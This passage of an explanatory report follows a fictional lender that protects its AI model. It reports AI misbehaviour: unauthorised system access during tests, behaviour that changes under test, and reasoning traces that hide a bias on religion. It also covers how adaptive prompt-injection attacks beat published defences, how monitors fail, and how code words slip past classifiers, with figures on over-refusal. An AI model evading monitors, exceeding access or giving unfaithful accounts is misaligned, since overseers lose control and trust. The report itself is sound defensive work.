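The lender doesn't use differential privacy for now. It wouldn't prevent copying, and it would make the model less accurate, so the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid. The lender would reconsider if its own tests showed that attackers could identify past borrowers. It would also have to review the officers' reports before switching to a linear model, because two reports could then be enough to copy the model.

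## Whether to show a language model's reasoning

The lender also has to decide whether to show applicants its assistant's reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer. The trace can run to several pages for a two-sentence reply. Applicants might find it reassuring, but it can expose private data and help a rival copy the model. It may also be a false account of how the model reached its answer.

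### What an applicant could see

The lender could show the full trace, a summary of it, or only the answer with links to the documents behind it.

| What the applicant sees | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Readers who can spot a mistake in it, outside researchers, and rivals who want to copy the model | The model's developer and anyone whose data the trace repeats |
| Summary | Readers who want a short account, and the developer, who reveals less | Readers, if the summary leaves out or invents a step |
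| Answer with sources | Readers who can check the source, and people whose data stays out of view | Anyone who wants to examine the model's reasoning |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that these companies send customers the full reasoning in encrypted form, sometimes with a readable summary. The customer's software sends the encrypted text back with the next message, so the company doesn't have to store it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't hide the reasoning in this way.

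### Private data in the trace

A model's reasoning often repeats text the model has read. If an applicant asks whether a payslip is recent enough, the reasoning might include the applicant's employer, salary and account number, and internal rules from the system prompt, even if the answer is only "Yes".

Panfilov and colleagues measured this problem in 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online with the encrypted reasoning still attached. The researchers found a way to read this reasoning, and the companies blocked the method after receiving their report. About 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one sensitive item in the reasoning. Sessions from real users rather than benchmark tests contained 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Secrets repeatedly ended up in the reasoning when an agent was asked to clean up a session before it was shared,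 because the agent listed them there so that it could remove them from the visible text.

These sessions came from sites where developers share code and data, so the 4.9% may not apply to conversations about loans. But the cause would apply to any assistant that handles confidential documents.

Hidden reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Developers train models to keep such information out of their replies, but are wary of training them on the content of their reasoning because this could make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Hiding the reasoning lets a model consider a harmful request without showing the user dangerous details.

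### Training a rival on a model's output

Distillation means training one model on another model's output. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can do it without permission, much as an attacker can copy a scoring model from its decisions.

Traces are valuable for distillation because they contain the steps as well as the result. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small model solved 74.9% of a set of school-level maths problems when trained on full traces, but only 6.1% when trained only on final answers.

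On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

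MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, or about four-fifths, and Anthropic says that campaign targeted coding and tool use. Hiding reasoning traces does little to protect abilities that a rival can learn from the visible output. It also doesn't stop a customer from asking for a new step-by-step explanation, as DeepSeek did.

The Fortune article *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to the accusation. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself faced accusations over how it collected training data, including a case about scraping Reddit. In September 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

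This criticism is about Anthropic's consistency and doesn't bear on whether the copying happened. A better reason for caution is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request data and information from industry partners, but its post doesn't include that evidence. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The post is good evidence that Anthropic found large, coordinated networks of accounts, but it doesn't show how much the copying improved the three companies' models.

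### How much hiding the trace protects a model

A rival may not need a model's real reasoning trace to imitate the model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a helper model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. They used this invented reasoning to train a small "student" model. Their target was GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that hides its traces.

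On a set of difficult exam problems in physics, chemistry and maths, the student scored 27.6% after training on the target's answers alone and 43.7% after training on the invented reasoning. On a separate maths test, the scores were 68.4% and 76.0%. Withholding the summaries lowered the scores from training on invented reasoning only a little, to 41.6% and 71.8%. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28.

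The attack helped less than it appears to from these numbers. The student had scored 71.2% on the maths test before this training, so it improved by less than five points there. Its coding score didn't improve. On the exam problems, it also reached 43.7% when the researchers trained it on traces from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, without using GPT-5.4 mini. The attack helped more when the rival had only a weak reasoning model to start from, raising the exam score from 19.7% to 31.6%.

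*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether users could get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. The researchers used open-weight models so that they could compare the exposed text with the original reasoning. Averaged over several tests, student models trained on the exposed text did 96.7% as well as those trained on the original reasoning. On one maths exam, however, the original reasoning from one model raised the student model's score from 32.2% to 48.5%, while the exposed text raised it to 35.2% at most. Some models also revealed much less than others. The researchers didn't test commercial systems.

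Hiding traces therefore prevents the simplest kind of copying, where a rival trains directly on the reasoning a model displays. It is a weak defence against a company that can run thousands of accounts and train its own helper model. Anthropic also looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, which could catch copying whether or not the rival wants traces.

### What users lose when reasoning is hidden

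Panfilov and colleagues worry that people can't see what hidden reasoning contains about them or how it influenced the model's actions. In real users' sessions, 64 of the sensitive items the researchers recovered appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory, and others may have remained in the encrypted text after the user deleted them from the visible part. Someone who removes a password from the visible part of a log could still unknowingly publish it in the encrypted text.

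Encryption also hides attacks from users. The researchers showed that someone could plant a malicious instruction in encrypted reasoning, where neither the user nor software that reads the visible conversation would find it.

Companies could tell users when hidden reasoning contains personal data. They could also delete the reasoning after each reply, which protects privacy but leaves nobody able to inspect it later. A safety argument for showing users the full reasoning is that many more people could then notice problems. Companies could consider no longer encrypting the reasoning of older models, since it is presumably less valuable to rivals.

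### How often traces mention what mattered

Users would benefit less from seeing the full trace if the trace left out what influenced the answer. Researchers look for such omissions by planting hints in questions, as in *Lie to Me*.

For *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), researchers used a black square as a hint, putting it beside the correct choice in several sample questions and then beside a possibly wrong choice in the final one. When models switched to the marked choice, a Qwen reasoning model mentioned the square 17% of the time, DeepSeek's model 25% and Google's Gemini 35%. The best model without a separate reasoning stage mentioned it only 3% of the time.

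*Lie to Me*, from March 2026, reported higher rates, which varied with both the model and the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that involved unethical behaviour and 69.9% of hints hidden in a question's metadata. Its experiments used different models and hints from the 2025 study, so the higher rates don't prove that traces have become more truthful.

A study of loan decisions found similar omissions with a less artificial cue than a black square. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications and changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair of applications identical except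 for religion, the model treated the applicant's debts as too high in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved applicants 4.8 percentage points more often if the application suggested they were proficient in English, and 4.4 percentage points more often if it had a formal tone. It also rarely gave these as reasons.

The method is designed to find influences that models leave out of their traces, so it can't show how often they leave things out in general. Many other influences did appear in the traces. An edited application may also differ from the original in ways the researchers didn't intend. Still, the religion example is a strong warning for lenders, because an applicant who read either trace would have found a sensible financial argument and no sign of what changed the decision.

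### Catching a problem and explaining a decision

An incomplete trace can still help the lender catch attacks. Suppose hidden text in payslips influences the assistant 100 times, and the traces mention it in 70 of those cases. Software that reads the traces could catch up to 70 of the attacks. But if the lender gave the same traces to applicants as explanations, 30 of them would leave out the hidden text that influenced the assistant. The lender has good reason to investigate a suspicious trace, but only weak evidence that nothing went wrong when a trace looks normal.

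Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers should test faithfulness and monitorability separately. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a false claim that an expert supported a wrong answer. In all 22 test cases, a second model acting as a monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the answer. But the monitor was also given the correct answers, and a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning trace helped the monitor.

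About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. The researchers then ran seven tests for a specific part of the model where the claim took effect, and found none. They conclude that their evidence supports using the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Monitors can also fail when they have all the information they need. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had a panel of three OpenAI models grade a DeepSeek model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The panel was given the code, the trace and the correct answer. Its grades matched those of human reviewers 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53%. In one case, all three models accepted a fluent description of a flaw that couldn't exist. The researchers expect newer models to make better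 monitors.

### Whether traces help people judge answers

A reasoning trace that doesn't reveal what caused an answer could still help a reader notice a mistake. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates, using science problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each group had 25 participants, and each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong.

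| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the full trace accepted many more correct answers but no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same as that of people who saw arguments for and against. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgments and could be due to chance.

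More worryingly, when participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. A reader's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a trace is useful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar problem in a study of 50 people. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step text.

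The evidence for sources is more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on AI answers, including wrong ones, while clickable sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

### Summaries and restricted access

A summary is shorter than a trace and can leave out private details, but summarising adds a step that can introduce errors. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a competition geometry problem. In the trace they recovered, the model started by recognising the problem and stating the answer, 60, before attempting any calculation. The summary described the model working through the geometry and didn't mention that it had started with the answer. The researchers found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but didn't measure how common they were.

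The lender could instead keep full traces for a few authorised reviewers, who could investigate suspicious behaviour without exposing the traces to every applicant. But an intruder could steal the stored traces, and applicants would have to trust reviewers whose work they couldn't check. This option works best if the lender keeps few traces and deletes them quickly.

### Traces altered to spoil copying

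Some researchers try to keep reasoning traces visible while making them less useful for training other models. Early methods often made the traces hard to read as well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace from one method that contains the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Another method, DOGe, produced the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". According to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), DOGe reduced the performance of copied models by only 4.38%.

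The reasoning can get worse while the final answer stays correct, so a test that checks only answers would miss the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking".

Newer methods aim for traces that read naturally. Hartman and colleagues delete sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. Deleting a sentence like "Wait, I made a mistake" leaves the text readable, but it makes the model appear more certain than it was and removes what an honest reader would need to find a weak point.

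*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a milder change that rewrites the trace while keeping its information. The researchers checked that the information was kept partly by asking people to compare the versions. The rewritten trace is better for readers who only want to follow the solution, but it is still a poor record of what the model wrote, and a reader who doesn't know about the rewriting may mistake it for the original.

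Altered traces can work well against a rival who trains on them directly. In the experiment with school-level maths problems, rewriting the traces reduced the small model's score from 74.9% to 13.6%. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a rival can ignore the altered trace and reconstruct the reasoning from the answers. The alterations would then mostly harm honest readers, who have no such alternative. An EU lender would also struggle to defend an altered trace as an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to someone's data.

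### What the lender's assistant shows

The lender's assistant gives applicants an answer with a link to the relevant paragraph of the lending policy, but doesn't show them its reasoning trace or a summary of it. If it tells a self-employed applicant to send two years of accounts, the applicant can open the policy and check whether it supports the answer, though the model may not have relied on that paragraph.

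The lender's main reason to hide the trace is to protect private data. Copying is mostly a problem for the company that developed the language model, although a trace could also reveal the lender's internal rules.

Applicants should still be able to see which of their data the assistant received. Under each answer, ordinary software adds a line from the action record, such as "The assistant opened your payslip of March 3 and our policy on proof of income."

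If the model's supplier provides readable traces, the lender's software scans them for warning signs, such as an instruction that came from an uploaded document. The software deletes each trace when the conversation ends unless the scan flagged it. Staff keep flagged traces with the case, and these may later serve as evidence. If the software flagged 0.5% of 1,000,000 messages a year and each trace took four minutes to read, staff would spend about 333 hours a year reading them.

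If the supplier provides only encrypted reasoning, the lender can't scan it and has to rely on monitoring the assistant's actions. The lender deletes the encrypted text at the end of each conversation and removes it from any logs before sharing them with a contractor.

Deleting traces makes some faults harder to investigate. If an applicant complains three weeks later about a strange answer, an engineer can rerun the question with the same documents and model version, but can't read the original reasoning. The trace might not have revealed the cause anyway. To find out whether the assistant gives worse answers to people who write poor English, for example, the engineer would have to ask the same questions in different styles and compare the answers. The lender uses invented applicants for these tests, so its engineers can read the full traces without seeing anyone's private data.

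## Testing security and explanations before release

Without exposing anyone's data, the lender can also use invented applicants to attack its own system before release, a practice known as red teaming. The lender tests the assistant, the scoring model and the refusal letters together, because a fix to one can damage another.

### Turning a threat into a test

The lender takes its test scenarios from the threat ranking, starting with the payslip that contains hidden text. Before testing begins, it defines what counts as a successful attack. Suppose testers upload 300 such payslips, the assistant proposes a false income 30 times, and employees reject 27 of those proposals. The attack produced a false proposal in 10% of attempts but corrupted a record in only 1%. The lender needs both figures because the second depends on employees as well as the model. If tired employees caught only half of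 the false proposals, it would rise to 5% with no change to the model.

Where possible, ordinary software should decide whether an attack succeeded, by checking which records changed and which emails were sent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored how well the agent's reply concealed the attack, so an attack that leaked data counted as a failure if the agent then admitted the leak. The lender would count that attack as a success for the attacker, because the data was still leaked.

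### An isolated copy of production

Testers attack a full copy of the system, with the same model version, permissions, filters and staff checks as the live service. The copy has a fake payment service and a mail server that delivers nothing.

The lender has to confirm that the copy is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents. Before each test, a lender's engineer therefore tries to reach an outside website from inside the copy, and the test starts only if the network blocks the attempt.

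A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. These audits did not test for prompt injection, but the same problem could affect a test that does. The lender can check by hiding a few harmless test payslips among the live service's ordinary work and comparing the results.

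### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

The easiest test replays a published list of attacks, but its results can be misleading. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks that it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target.

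An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 published defences. In one method, a language model suggests variations of an attack, a program scores the results, and the next round starts from the best variations. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

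Some of the defences add instructions that mark or repeat trusted text. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from a hidden instruction. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about it and 95% when they knew its design, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

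The 90% figure does not predict how often real attacks will succeed. The researchers used a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks relied on a filter's confidence scores, which the lender's applicants never see. None of the 12 defences resembled CaMeL, which limits what a deceived model can do. The study is still strong evidence that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

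Human testers are still worth hiring. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively broke every one. The lender gives its testers the design documents, shows them the result of each attempt and lets them try again. It keeps the fixed list as a quick daily check for faults that an update has brought back.

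### What public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their operators' rules in 44 scenarios. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Participants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is a good reason for the lender to spend more of its testing time on uploaded documents than on chat messages.

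Dziemian and colleagues' competition tested 13 newer models on hidden instructions alone. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew the exact action they had to cause and could read the conversation up to that point, which a real attacker usually can't. But they could plant text in only one place and couldn't continue the attack over several turns.

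Success rates also depend on what the researchers divide by. Zou and colleagues' competition produced about 62,000 successes, or 3.4% of all attempts, but they report an overall rate of 12.7% because they count user sessions instead. Dziemian and colleagues' 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the attacks participants chose to submit for judging. A supplier who quotes a success rate to the lender should say what it was divided by.

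CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, based on the same data as Dziemian and colleagues' paper, reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The lender can therefore learn more by testing with a small set of attacks that broke a strong model than with a large set that broke a weak one.

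Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran both competitions, has repeated the second one several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is also offering prizes for attacks on the agent software that companies actually use, which is closer to what the lender needs to test.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

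P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Even at 0.5%, the lowest rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the chance is 39%.

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the lender can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Smaller tests can't rule out much higher rates. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences, uses a slightly more cautious formula and notes that the rate could still be as high as 8.8% after 40 runs with no successes.

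So even if all 300 test attempts fail, the chance of a break-in over the next 100 could still be 63%. To bring that figure below 5%, the lender would need about 5,840 attempts without a success. Automated tools can make that many, but the result would cover only attacks like the ones they tried, and a new kind of attack could still succeed every time.

Real attempts are not independent either. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios break easily while others resist attack no matter how many times someone tries.

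An average success rate hides differences between scenarios. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on average across ten scenarios, they might succeed 10% of the time in one and never in the other nine. An attacker who finds the weak scenario has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) therefore also counts how many cases at least one attack breaks. CAISI recommends reporting results for each harmful task separately because the consequences differ so much. In its tests, sending a harmless email and stealing a user's largest files both counted as one success.

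### Injection rates in late 2026

Most of the recent figures are about Claude because Anthropic publishes detailed rates for its models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
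| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

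Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one setting and 78.6% in another, so the lender can't assume that a rate in a supplier's document applies to its own assistant. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is an excellent result, but its failure rate on similar scenarios could still be about 2.3%. The result also comes from Anthropic's own software, which has different tools and safeguards from the lender's.

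Later models have held or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 1, calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included, although Anthropic found the model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The best models are now much harder to deceive than those of early 2025, but the remaining rate of successful attacks still matters for an assistant that reads thousands of strangers' documents.

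### Counting honest requests that fail

An assistant that refused everything would pass every attack test. The lender therefore also runs 2,000 legitimate requests, including some that look suspicious, such as a payslip with a note to disregard an earlier version. It counts a request as failed if the assistant refuses it, asks for unnecessary proof or does the wrong thing.

More secure models are often less useful. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with more legitimate security tasks than any other model Anthropic compared, but it also refused the fewest malicious requests.

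If the lender's assistant wrongly refused 1% of the 1,000,000 messages it receives a year and an employee spent five minutes on each refusal, the work would take about 833 hours a year, and the applicants would have to wait.

### Do the letters match the model?

To test the refusal letters, the lender takes 500 past refusals. For each refusal, software replaces the factors named in the letter with values from a similar applicant whom the model approved, then runs the model again. It replaces the named factors together because any one of them may be enough for a refusal. It then does the same with an equal number of factors that the letter left out. If the letter named the right factors, replacing them should lower the predicted risk more than replacing the others.

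Explanations should also be stable. If an applicant's income changes from $31,000 to $31,050 and the score barely moves, the main reasons should stay the same. LIME can give different reasons for the same application because it randomly alters copies of it. The lender generates each explanation five times and investigates any letter whose reasons change.

### Explanations that hide a forbidden factor

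Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone could build a discriminatory model whose explanations looked innocent. LIME and SHAP use altered copies of an application, many of which look unlike any real one, so the researchers trained a second model to recognise them. Their system sent real applications to a model that discriminated and the altered copies to a harmless one, so the explanations mostly described the harmless model. One demonstration used German credit data and a model that decided by gender alone.

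In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) responded by using altered copies that look more like real data, which makes it harder to deceive the explanation method. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) then showed that a dishonest company can mislead an auditor without changing the model. SHAP compares each application with a set of others, and the company can choose a set that makes the forbidden factor look unimportant.

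The lender's auditor therefore chooses the comparison data and doesn't rely on attributions alone. If a model uses gender as an input, the auditor changes only the gender on real applications and counts how many decisions change. The edited applications still look realistic, so a model disguised like the one Slack and colleagues built would probably process them as real ones, and its changed decisions would reveal the discrimination. The lender's own model never receives gender, but it could use a substitute, such as whether the applicant's employer has mostly female staff. To check for this, the auditor compares approval rates for men and women with similar repayment histories.

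The lender also needs to test the audit. Without telling the auditor, an engineer trains a copy of the model to discriminate and disguises the discrimination. If the auditor approves the copy, the lender fixes the audit before using it on the real model.

### Can readers act on them?

An accurate refusal letter is of little use if applicants can't act on it. The lender gives 40 people outside the company an invented applicant's payslip and refusal letter. Half of the letters state the wrong income. The lender then asks each person what they would do next. A person succeeds by disputing the income if it is wrong, or by choosing a change that would lead to approval if it is correct, but saying that the letter was clear doesn't count as a success.

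If 32 of the 40 succeed, the rate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. A test this size is large enough to identify a confusing letter, but too small to show which of two good letters is better.

In a harder version of the test for loan officers, the lender plants errors in 20 of 100 reports, then counts how many errors the officers find and how many correct scores they mistakenly overrule.

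### Measuring leakage in the same test

The people testing the explanations also try to exploit them. *SoK* recommends stating who requests an explanation, whose record it describes and who the attacker is, since these can be three different people. The lender therefore simulates attacks by a fraudster who collects letters about invented applicants and a thief who steals a real applicant's letter.

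To test how much the letters help someone copy the scoring model, one team trains an imitation on 100 decisions and another trains one on the same decisions plus their letters. The marginal leakage is how much more often the second imitation agrees with the real model.

To test whether the system leaks membership, the testers receive data on 1,000 past borrowers and the same kinds of data on 1,000 similar people who never borrowed. They tune their attack so that it wrongly flags 1% of the non-borrowers, or ten people. Guessing at the same rate would flag about ten borrowers, so a much higher number would show that the letters or decisions leak membership.

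### The lender's release table

The lender sets its limits before the test, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results. All the results here are invented.

| Measure | Limit | First version | With a strict filter | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 600 attempts | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest requests that fail, out of 2,000 | At most 20 | 8 | 120 | 14 |
| Letters that name the right factors, out of 500 | At least 475 | 481 | 481 | 481 |
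| Readers who choose a useful step, out of 40 | At least 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Extra agreement the letters give a copied model | At most 2 points | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Past borrowers identified, out of 1,000 | At most 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first version fails the security test because attacks succeed 1.5% of the time. Engineers add a filter that blocks any document containing anything that resembles an instruction. It stops every attack but also rejects 6% of honest requests, or 60,000 a year, which would take employees 5,000 hours to handle. The engineers remove the filter and redesign the assistant so that the part that reads payslips can return only a number, and this version passes every test.

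If a system meets the limit of zero successes in 600 attempts, similar attacks probably succeed less than 0.5% of the time. If fraudsters uploaded 1,000 doctored payslips a year, up to five might succeed and cost the lender $50,000. A lender that couldn't accept that loss would need a larger test or another safeguard.

The letters can fail in the same way. Suppose a new letter gives the points for each factor and three alternative offers. In the reader test, 37 people succeed instead of 33, but the copied model's extra agreement rises from one point to seven. The new letter passes as an explanation but fails on leakage, and the gain of four readers could be due to chance, so the lender keeps the old letter. An average of all the scores would have hidden the problem, so every row has to pass.

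After each fix, different testers attack the system with new documents, because the engineers may have blocked only the nine attacks they had seen, and repeating those nine would show little about whether the system resists others.

### When to test again

| What changed | What the lender repeats |
|---|---|
| The language model, its instructions or a filter | Attack tests and honest requests |
| A tool, data source or permission | Every test, with new scenarios for the change |
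| The scoring model | Tests of letters, hidden factors and leakage |
| The wording or detail of the letters | Reader and leakage tests |
| A new kind of attack appears, or a real one succeeds | That attack and variations on it, within days |
| Nothing for three months | Attack tests, with different testers |

To catch unannounced changes to a hosted model, the lender runs 50 fixed requests every night and compares the answers with earlier ones. If the answers suddenly differ, it runs the same tests as for an announced update.

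### Giving the assistant more freedom in stages

Even a good test misses problems that only real applicants cause, so the lender releases the assistant gradually.

| Stage | Users | What the assistant may do | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | Answer questions about lending policy | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 1% of applicants | The same | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 10% of applicants | Also read uploads and propose income changes, which an employee confirms | 3 months |
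| 4 | All applicants | The same | No limit |

Stage 2 produces about 770 messages. If no serious fault appears, the rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 4,000 faulty replies a year once everyone uses the assistant. Stage 3 produces about 25,000 messages, and finding no serious faults there lowers the possible total to around 120 a year. The lender moves to the next stage only if the release table still passes, and goes back a stage if a serious fault appears.

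The lender keeps requiring employees to confirm the assistant's income changes, although dropping this check would save 1,000 hours of work a year. After about eight weeks at stage 4, employees will have checked 3,000 proposals. Even if every one was correct, the error rate could still be 0.1%, or 20 of the 20,000 changes a year. If each error led to a $10,000 loss, the total would be $200,000, far more than the employees' time costs. Those 3,000 proposals would also have come almost entirely from honest applicants, so the lender would learn little from them about what an attacker could do without the check.

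## Detecting, investigating and recovering from attacks

Some attacks will succeed even against a system that passed every release test, so the lender has to monitor the assistant while it runs and keep records good enough to reconstruct an attack afterwards.

### Rules

A rule raises an alert when activity matches a fixed condition, for example when the assistant tries to open more than three customers' files in one conversation. Rules take little computing power to run, and an analyst can see exactly why one raised an alert. But they miss attacks that nobody anticipated, and broad rules can raise more alerts than analysts can read.

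In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested detection methods in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. Checking each event against a list of known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to 100 a day, the same method found 1%. A method that added up weak signals about the same person or device, and gave rare signals more weight, found 49% with a limit of ten false alarms a day.

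The simulation had unusually complete logs, so these are best-case results. The lender can still use the idea of considering events together. A late-night login, a new bank account and a refused file request may each be harmless, but an analyst should look at an applicant who has all three on the same day.

### Classifiers on messages and replies

A classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It can check a message before the assistant reads it, or a reply before the user sees it. It works better when it reads both together, because attackers can tell the assistant to use code words that make the reply look harmless, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals.

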